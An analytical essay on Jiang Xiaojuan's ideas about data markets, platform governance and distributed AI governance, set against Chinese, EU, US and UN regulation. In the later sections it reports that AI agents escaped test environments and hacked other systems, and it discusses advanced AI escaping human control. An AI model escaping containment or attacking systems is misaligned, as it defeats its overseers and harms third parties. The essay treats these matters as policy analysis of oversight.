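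In July 2026 an official of the National Data Administration encouraged intermediaries to try swapping data for other data, orders, services, models or "scenarios", meaning real settings in which a firm can use its technology. Barter lets the parties trade without setting a price, but each must want what the other has.

Official counts of progress are weak evidence of whether any of this works. A three-year plan from the end of 2023 called for more than 300 model applications of data by the end of 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Han Kun (2024), *“三年行动计划”发布*. By June 2026 the agency had published guides to 760 typical scenarios, People's Daily Online reported. Publishing a guide to using data doesn't mean that firms exchanged any, or that anyone became more productive.

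Public data is the easiest case economically. Taxpayers have already paid for data such as weather records and bus timetables, and serving another user costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is close to zero. Zhou wants a national regulation on opening public data, and Duan and Li want the government to build a common base for it. Ministries have an ambitious plan of this kind. *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a single catalogue for finding and using most public, company and personal data by 2029. Construction begins only in 2027, and the document doesn't name the ministries responsible.

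Provinces may favour the opposite approach. Yicai (2026) reported in *刘烈宏赴江西省调研数据要素市场化配置改革工作推进情况* that Jiangxi relies on a provincial data group as an important vehicle for its data reforms. If such a company has to fund itself through sales, it has a reason to charge for records that would do more good if they were free.

### Platforms as firms and rule-makers

Platforms hold much commercial data. In a 2021 article on market order and platform governance, Jiang and Huang Yingxuan treated platforms as both firms and rule-makers. An online marketplace earns commissions and competes for customers. It also decides which sellers may join, how high each ranks in search results and what happens to those who sell fakes.

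These roles often support each other. Buyers leave a marketplace full of fakes, so the company has its own reason to catch the sellers, and it can see transactions that inspectors don't. The roles conflict when the company sells its own goods alongside its merchants', or writes rules that keep merchants off competing platforms. Sun Jin and Cai Qianmeng (2023), in *公平竞争原则下数字平台治理的规则补正*, attribute much of the difficulty to the blurred boundary between the two roles, and propose reforming both competition law and the platforms' internal rules.

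In a speech at Tsinghua on 3 July 2025, Jiang proposed that public authority impose a thin layer of "hard rules", such as duties to disclose information, and that platforms and communities add a wide variety of "soft rules", such as terms of service and industry codes. *On Gov-Market Boundary in the Digital Era*, by the blogger aritang, summarises the speech in English. Jiang cited an encouraging case in which complaints from users made Tencent rewrite the terms of its Yuanbao chatbot before regulators reacted.

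Complaints like these work when a company fears losing the people who complain. A chatbot's users can switch to another one in a minute, but a merchant who leaves a marketplace loses years of reviews, a place in the search results and most of the regular customers. Suppose a merchant sells 600,000 yuan of goods a year on the largest marketplace and 400,000 on a smaller one, and the largest demands exclusivity. The merchant obeys, because refusing puts more sales at risk. The smaller marketplace then has fewer goods and attracts fewer buyers, which gives the next merchant even less reason to refuse.

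Disclosure wouldn't help this merchant, who already knows the terms. Chinese traders call the practice "choose one of two", and Wang Xiaoye reviews it as one of the main types of case in a special journal section on platform antitrust, *平台经济反垄断法治问题研究*. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for conduct of this kind going back to 2015.

Prices are a poor guide to a platform's market power. Bai Xuejie and Na Meiya (2023), in *数字平台企业市场力量的特殊性及其反垄断监管的研究*, distinguish a platform's control over its own prices from its ability to raise its rivals' costs, and trace both to its data. An app that is free to users can still have great power to raise rivals' costs. Competition can't restrain a company able to weaken its competitors, so regulators have to act on this second kind of power.

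Regulators also have to act in time. China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2008, but regulators did not publicly investigate any Chinese internet company under it until late 2020. Du Liqun, an economist at Peking University, describes how early leniency was followed by restricted dealing and monopoly. The delay may have helped the industry grow, and nobody knows how many useful services stricter rules would have prevented. But a fine doesn't make buyers and sellers leave a platform once they have gathered there.

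*中国互联网平台的反垄断监管* (2024), by Chen Hongmin, Chen Zhihong and Yang Yunpeng, recommends being lenient about platforms' size and strict about their conduct. That fits Jiang's thin layer of hard rules well, provided the layer includes a ban on forced exclusivity and a right for merchants to take their sales records and reviews with them. That right would strengthen the competition on which her soft rules depend, because it makes leaving a platform easier. It also suits the Data 20 Articles, which call for breaking up "data monopolies", according to the summary attached to the English translation of the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions*. Size still matters when a large platform proposes to buy a young competitor, because regulators have to decide before there is any bad conduct to punish.

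### What the state can now see

Digital technology has made both platforms and the state more powerful. Jiang's speech was mainly about whether the state should do more now that it knows more. She argued that the technology doesn't settle this, because it has improved markets and civil society as much as government.

She began with what officials have gained. Beijing's 12345 hotline handles about 80,000 requests and complaints from residents a day, according to aritang's summary, and AI helps to record them, sort them into more than 2,000 categories and send each to the right office. The summary gives a response rate of 99%, a resolution rate of 96% and a satisfaction rate of 97%, and the city publicly holds the lowest-ranked units to account. She also cited the "excavator index", which tracks 85% of active machines nationwide and so gives the central government information about construction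 that local officials can't embellish.

Both examples are persuasive about information, but the hotline's scores should be read with caution. Even at a 96% resolution rate, about 3,200 requests a day go unresolved. Satisfaction is higher than resolution, so either the two rates cover different callers or some callers said they were satisfied even though their problem remained. Units that face consequences for low scores have a reason to press callers for high ones, which would bring back the distortion the system was meant to remove.

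Another limit of the excavator index is that it shows whether machines are digging but not whether anyone needs what is being built. Manufacturers can use the same readings to decide where to stock spare parts, and lenders can use them to check whether a borrower's machines are working, which supports Jiang's point that better information helps private decisions too.

Zhu Xinyi and Yu Jianxing (2025), in *市场监管数字平台何以存续*, asked why some digital systems that Chinese market regulators build survive while others exist in name only. They found that political demand was the strongest trigger for launching a system, but it could also lead officials to choose technology that didn't suit the regulatory task. The systems that lasted served long-term goals, improved what regulators knew and eased the tension between acting lawfully and acting fast.

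Jiang's refusal to choose between state and market has some statistical support. Zhao Conghui and He Sijin (2025), in *政府与市场如何协同激发数字经济活力?*, compared 31 Chinese provinces to find which combinations of nine conditions go with a lively digital economy. They found seven, five of which involved both government and market. All seven included new infrastructure, government skill in managing data, digital patents and skilled people. But nine conditions can combine in 512 ways, far more than 31 provinces can test, and having many digital patents is itself close to being a sign of a lively digital economy. The study is consistent with Jiang's view but does not show what would happen if a province enlarged its government's role.

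### Street libraries and the power to choose

Jiang warned that even when the state can provide a service, the market may do so more cheaply and with more variety. She gave the example of unmanned libraries, which governments built on city streets, stocked with few titles, rarely updated and eventually took down. WeChat Read, Tencent's e-book service, reaches hundreds of millions of people with a constantly updated catalogue that is partly free and partly paid.

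The comparison sets a bad public service against a very good private one. It is a convincing argument against putting boxes of old books on pavements, but a weaker one against public libraries, which also serve children without phones and readers who can't pay. A city that wants poor residents to read more could buy them access to e-books from several competing companies, which would be closer to the cooperation between state and market that Jiang recommends.

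Jiang was more worried about the state's power to choose who gets access to the real settings where AI needs practice, which costs the state little to use. In China, public bodies control many of these settings, including hospitals, emergency services, city management and low-altitude airspace for drones. Choosing who may enter therefore allocates resources, even without a subsidy. She pointed to the electric-car maker BYD, which relied on local governments to use its vehicles in public transport before they were commercially viable.

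BYD shows that the power to allocate scenarios can do good, but people remember the case because it succeeded. Two companies might have equally good software for sorting hospital patients by urgency, and a city might choose one of them for its hospitals. After a year, that company would have experience from a million cases and results to show, while the other would have neither. A second city could then compare the two fairly and pick the same company, but the first city's choice would have decided the outcome in both. This is why Jiang thinks the power will matter even after the AI industry has matured.

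She added that the technical complexity of data and AI projects can hide rigged procurement. An official who wants a friend's company to win can require a feature that only its product has, and an auditor who doesn't understand the software can't tell whether the feature is really needed. The swaps that the National Data Administration now encourages could make the problem worse, because when a public body gives a company a scenario in return for data, an auditor has no price to compare.

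Jiang's strict disclosure rule would help more here than it helps merchants who cannot leave a platform. A city could publish what each company received and gave, run trials with more than one supplier, and set a date to reopen its choice of supplier. It could also let the losing companies train on suitably anonymised records from the trial. That would reduce the winner's head start without taking any data away from the hospitals.

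## Who does she think should govern AI, in China and across borders?

Jiang proposed governing platforms with a small body of public law and, beneath it, a wide variety of private rules. She argues for much the same approach to AI in her October 2025 paper for *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊), a Shanghai journal. She says governments should keep working on AI laws, but that for now companies, users and technical bodies will do much of the practical work by agreeing on rules among themselves.

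### Many principles, few rules

Between 2016 and June 2022, governments, companies, universities and professional bodies issued at least 200 sets of ethical principles for AI. Most include the same principles, such as safety, transparency, fairness, privacy and human control. Jiang finds that little action has followed. The EU's AI Act took three years and four months to go from proposal to law, and ChatGPT was released in the meantime and disrupted its design. South Korea passed a similar law in early 2025, and by July its science ministry was openly considering changes to the timetable.

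She puts this down to three weaknesses of regulators. They know less than the people they regulate. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, knows more than a ministry about what can go wrong there. Regulators also have weaker incentives, because an official gains little by regulating a product well, while the hospital's supplier earns money by improving it. And they move more slowly, taking years to write a law when a new model takes months.

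Jiang adds a political reason, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how the rules would affect them. Jiang thinks something like this veil once made public decisions easier to accept. Now everyone can find out what they would lose under a rule, so those who would lose are less willing to accept it for the good of society. Private rules avoid this problem only because a company that dislikes them can stay out.

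### Distributed AI governance

Jiang's alternative is distributed AI governance (分布式AI治理), which she defines as decentralised communities whose members start from shared ideas, follow common rules on AI and rely on technical means to trust one another. The name comes from computing, where many machines share a task and the failure of one doesn't stop the others. The technical means might be a safety test that every member runs, or a smart contract, which is a program that carries out agreed terms automatically.

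She contrasts this with centralised governance, in which public authorities make and enforce uniform rules through law. She illustrates the difference with the programmer Eric Raymond's comparison of closed software to a cathedral, where a few people decide for everyone, and open-source software to a bazaar, where companies choose their partners and can leave. She also quotes Raymond's maxim that with enough eyes on a program, all its bugs are shallow.

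The maxim works for open-source software because anyone can read the code. Many of the leading AI models are closed, so having more people look for problems doesn't help much. Magdalena Skipper, editor-in-chief of *Nature*, told a Beijing forum in March 2026 that frontier AI research is done mainly in private companies, mostly unpublished and without peer review, according to a summary by the China Development Research Foundation (2026).

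Most of Jiang's paper concerns why a company would join such a community. She gives six reasons, each of which has a weak spot.

| Reason to join | One of Jiang's examples | When it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Five American technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 | Members can ignore its advice without penalty |
| Reputation | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016, after it posted racist remarks | The public can't see the fault |
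| Technical communities | Engineering and standards bodies publish standards for AI design and management | A company follows the procedure but the product still does harm |
| Tools | Software detects forged images and audits algorithms | Forgers improve too |
| Competition | Users can switch to another AI in a few clicks | An employer or a school chose the AI |
| Foreign markets | Shared safety tests reduce the cost of complying in many countries | Governments don't accept the test |

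Competition can also work against safety, because companies benefit from releasing models before their rivals do. Jiang's best evidence of voluntary restraint is the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon had adopted by 2025. Each company promises not to deploy a model that could cause serious harm without adequate safeguards. But each sets its own danger threshold, judges its own safeguards, and can rewrite the promise when a rival pulls ahead.

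### Five days in March

The case Jiang tells most fully is the Yuanbao dispute. In late February 2025 the chatbot's new terms of use gave Tencent an irrevocable, permanent and free licence to whatever users uploaded and whatever the chatbot produced for them. Users protested, and some called for a boycott. Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March:

1. It deleted "irrevocable" and "permanent", and let users contact the company to refuse the licence.
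2. On 4 March it switched off by default the programme that used people's content to improve the product, and stated that rights in the content belonged to users or other rightful owners.
3. On 5 March it apologised and promised not to use content to improve its models under the default settings.

Jiang stresses that the government said nothing throughout, and perhaps hadn't yet heard of the dispute. No regulator could have acted so fast, so the case is good evidence for her view. But it was also about as favourable a case as she could have found, because the offending words were in a public document and the people who read them were the people they harmed, who could easily leave.

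The law also played a larger part than the regulators did, since China's Personal Information Protection Law already obliged companies to tell users how they handle personal data. Users can read Tencent's new promise, but checking whether the company keeps it takes an auditor with a right of entry, because training happens on Tencent's own servers.

Another of her examples gives users too much credit. Jiang writes that OpenAI responded to criticism in 2023 by promising not to train on conversations unless users opted in. OpenAI made that promise to customers of its programming interface, while ordinary ChatGPT users had to opt out. A regulator helped to force the company to offer that opt-out, which it introduced in April 2023, a few weeks after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

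### What she leaves to the state

Jiang does not want to rely only on companies governing themselves. Voluntary communities can't impose heavy penalties, and she says they don't work at all on military, ethnic and national questions. She wants public authorities to punish serious misuse, such as terrorism and deliberate disinformation. They should also require openness, protect people who lose their jobs to AI, and signal which directions they approve of.

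She generally prefers punishing the misuse of AI to trying to prevent it. She compares AI to knives and cars, which can kill but are too useful to ban, so the law punishes the people who misuse them. She makes an exception for high-risk fields such as the military and finance, where she wants stricter controls in advance. The comparison is sensible for most uses of AI, but it fails where one misuse can do enormous damage or where the police can't reach the culprit, such as a fraudster abroad who uses AI to imitate the voices of thousands of people's relatives.

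Jiang calls compulsory openness a basic condition of AI governance, because only developers really know how their algorithms run. She would let public bodies or approved researchers obtain platforms' data to study algorithms and online content. Without such access, a company's reputation suffers only from the faults it fails to hide.

Signalling covers guidance, public criticism and summoning executives for talks while formal law is still being developed. Jiang compares it to *li* (礼), the rules of proper conduct in traditional China, which were soft rules but relied on official recognition. Signalling takes little time or effort, but it gives officials influence that no statute defines and no court reviews. It is odd that she recommends it so soon after warning about officials' power to choose who may enter a hospital or an airspace.

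### Reasonable, and socially agreed

In *数智时代的秩序重构与治理合作* (2025), an article in issue 5 of *Management World* (管理世界), Jiang proposed two tests for whether this mixture of rules was producing good AI. A technology is reasonable (合理) if it brings efficiency, higher welfare and fair distribution. It is socially agreed (合意) if it has the widest public consensus available. Experts can measure much of what makes a technology reasonable, but Jiang insists that only the public can decide whether it is socially agreed.

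In her Chongqing speech of March 2026, which *AI for Good* summarises, she placed a third test between the other two, on the benefits that GDP misses. She also applied the first test to AI, and said it easily passes on productivity but currently fails on fairness because of its effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

The second test matters most for changes to human beings. Jiang says that science used to discover the laws of nature but now creates conditions that never existed, and that AI speeds up work that could alter human bodies, reproduction, thinking and even consciousness. Such changes may be irreversible and affect everyone. Geneticists know more than other people about how to edit an embryo, but they have no greater right to decide whether humanity should do it. So scientists must disclose all the possible consequences, and society must have time to debate them.

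Suppose a brain implant that improved memory were cheap, safe and available to everyone. It might well be reasonable, but the public could still refuse it for fear that employers would soon expect everybody to have one. Under Jiang's test, that refusal would be decisive.

She calls the consensus the "greatest common divisor" (最大公约数) of public opinion, a standard expression in Chinese politics. Adding numbers to a set can shrink their greatest common divisor, and similarly, the more groups take part, the less they may all accept. The October paper sets no threshold for how much agreement is enough and offers no procedure for finding out.

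Jiang also claims that distributed governance moves AI towards what is socially agreed, since only people who accept a community's rules will join it. This reasoning works for a chatbot's terms of use, but it fails for embryo editing, where a clinic, its investors and its patients could agree on rules that affect many people who never joined. Only a law can bind people outside the community, so her best argument for public consent supports centralised governance, though the summary's examples of what the state should prohibit are privacy violations, disinformation and terrorism.

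### Harms that users don't see, or don't mind

At the Chengdu forum in May 2026, Jiang said that governments should strictly prevent serious dangers to the state and society, but otherwise rely more on responsive regulation, which means acting on problems after they appear. She argued that AI models and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) cannot survive without users, and that nobody would use them if they launched malicious attacks against the will of companies and citizens, according to Tsinghua PBCSF's summary.

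That is plausible for an agent that cheats its own user and gets caught, but much less plausible when the agent harms someone else. If an agent saves a shop 1,000 yuan a month by copying data from small websites, and this costs the websites' owners 3,000 yuan, the shop still benefits from keeping it. A criminal wants an agent that attacks other people, and a teenager may want an addictive feed.

Customers can't prevent some harms by switching to another product, because those harms happen before there are any users. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

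Responsive regulation worked in the cases Jiang cites. When researchers and lawyers began submitting references that AI had invented, journals and bar associations introduced checks. Anyone can look up a reference, and a journal can retract an article. But in the Xinhua programme *向善而行：人工智能时代如何迈向全球治理* (2026), Hu Jie, a professor of practice at a Shanghai finance school, argues that many of AI's effects are irreversible. Zhong Junhao of Shanghai's AI industry association said in the same programme that innovating first and regulating later no longer suits a technology that is entering the physical world. He described how Shanghai tests the models behind surgical robots and keeps a record that lets investigators trace a failure, while still quickly approving widely useful applications that pose little danger to patients.

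Zhang Jianhua, who directs a research centre on financial regulation at Tsinghua, went further at the Chengdu forum. He called for "penetrative supervision", which looks through a product's outward form to what happens underneath. He would ban financial firms from using AI with customers if nobody can adequately explain how it works, and allow such AI only for internal testing and helping staff. Since nobody can fully explain a large language model, a strict reading would keep nearly all of them away from customers. It would also leave a gap, because a loan officer could still read the model's advice and repeat it to a customer.

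Jiang writes in her October paper that developers can't yet make large models fully explainable, so the aim should be to limit the damage. But like Zhang, she wants stricter controls in finance, so they differ mainly on how strict those controls should be. A workable compromise would be to judge the decision instead of the model. A bank that refuses a loan would have to give reasons that a person can check, whatever software it used.

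Loss of control is the hardest case for her. The October paper reports a general belief that the greatest potential danger is very advanced AI escaping human control and defeating people, but it proposes no specific measure against this. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is young, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and once they do, control is slow and expensive. Responsive regulation accepts that control will be slow and expensive, which is fine if control is still possible. But regulators couldn't respond to an AI that had already escaped their control, and the threat of losing customers wouldn't restrain an AI that no longer needed them.

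Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, took a firmer line in March 2026, saying that people must never let AI develop abilities beyond human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation (2026). Jiang could adopt this position with little change to her own by counting loss of control among the serious dangers she already wants governments to prevent. That would mean testing the most capable models before release and monitoring them during training.

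### Have central rules stalled?

Jiang's complaint about slow laws was fair to the EU when she wrote it, but less fair to China. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had a milder final version in force by August, about nine months after ChatGPT appeared. A comprehensive law is taking longer. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, noted that China had committed itself to drafting one. It shares Jiang's caution and warns against the early, strict and all-embracing rules that anxiety about risk might produce.

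Elsewhere, her account is out of date. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents, according to Reuters. Some lawyers say the act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

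American states have acted too. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the act covers. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

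California's law weakens Jiang's complaint but supports part of her theory. Companies wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then made publishing them compulsory. Jiang expected distributed rules to become centralised in this way. She also expected central rules to fail and new private ones to replace them. Slow legislation is easier to defend when legislators have working examples to copy. Sun Jin and Pazilya Yusup, who compare American, European and Chinese law in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026), agree that law lags behind technology. They recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before general rules apply.

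### Across borders

In June 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Jiang said in October 2025 that there had been no real progress in two years. She also thinks AI differs importantly from nuclear weapons, because AI companies depend on the public every day, whereas arms control concerns governments.

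Two years is a short trial, given that the atomic agency came into being in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. A better objection is that AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone with a model's file can copy it. Even so, the largest models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could count. Dependence on the public does little to restrain an army's AI, as Jiang's own exception for military matters implies.

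Her view of companies abroad builds on her 2019 work with Luo Libin on services that cross borders through networks. In October 2026 she argued that AI companies are increasingly "born global". Older Chinese companies imported technology, built a product at home and then exported it. AI companies design for the whole world from the start, helped by open-source models and the low cost of reusing a model. She said that serving a billion users is not very different for the supplier from serving 100 million, according to *江小涓：AI时代是原生全球化时代* (2026), a Sina Finance report. This is less true of a chatbot than of a song, because a chatbot uses computing power for every answer.

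Such companies face many countries' rules at once. Jiang told an investment conference that they must consider data use and privacy from the design stage, China Securities Journal reported in *江小涓：AI创新“生而为全球”* (2026). According to the Sina report, she wants companies to build compliance into their processes, covering tax, carbon emissions and employment as well as data. She also asks the Chinese government to align with demanding international trade rules on subsidies, intellectual property and data.

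Her leading example is TikTok, which she says adapted to foreign languages, cultures and legal requirements from its founding. According to the report, over 60% of its revenue comes from overseas, which is puzzling because the app doesn't operate in mainland China. Despite TikTok's efforts to comply, India banned it in 2020, the United States passed a law in 2024 to force its sale, and Ireland's data regulator fined it 530 million euros in 2025, largely over transfers of Europeans' data to China. A company can reduce its fines through good conduct, but it can't remove another government's distrust of its home country that way.

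Born-global companies also benefit more from common public rules than Jiang's theory of governance suggests. If 30 countries each require their own safety test at 200,000 yuan, a start-up pays 6 million yuan. One shared test would save it 5.8 million, but only if all 30 governments accept the result. Jiang's paper describes efforts to create shared tests, including a standard for testing AI agents that Ant Group, Tsinghua and others wrote with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments still decide whether to accept a test that companies and engineers write.

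Xi Jinping put governments first in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for a global framework based on broad consensus, with an important role for the UN. He and Jiang both speak of consensus and openness, but Xi means agreement among states. He also insists twice in the speech on preparing for dangers before they arrive, which fits poorly with her preference for responding afterwards.

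China has also shown that states can found an international body quickly. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, CCTV reported in *人工智能如何发展治理* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Xi presented the organization as an answer to developing countries' calls for help with AI. He did not mention inspections, which made it hard for states to agree on the atomic agency. In October Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang invited foreign executives and scholars to support the organization and take part, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), so companies may have a role in it.

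The UN has chosen discussion over inspection as well. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that meets every year from 2026. *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security* (Jiang Tianjiao, 2026) describes them as part of a wider search for balance between development and safety. The panel could supply some of the knowledge that Jiang Xiaojuan says regulators lack. But the Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and she thinks military AI is one of the fields where voluntary communities can't work and states have to act.
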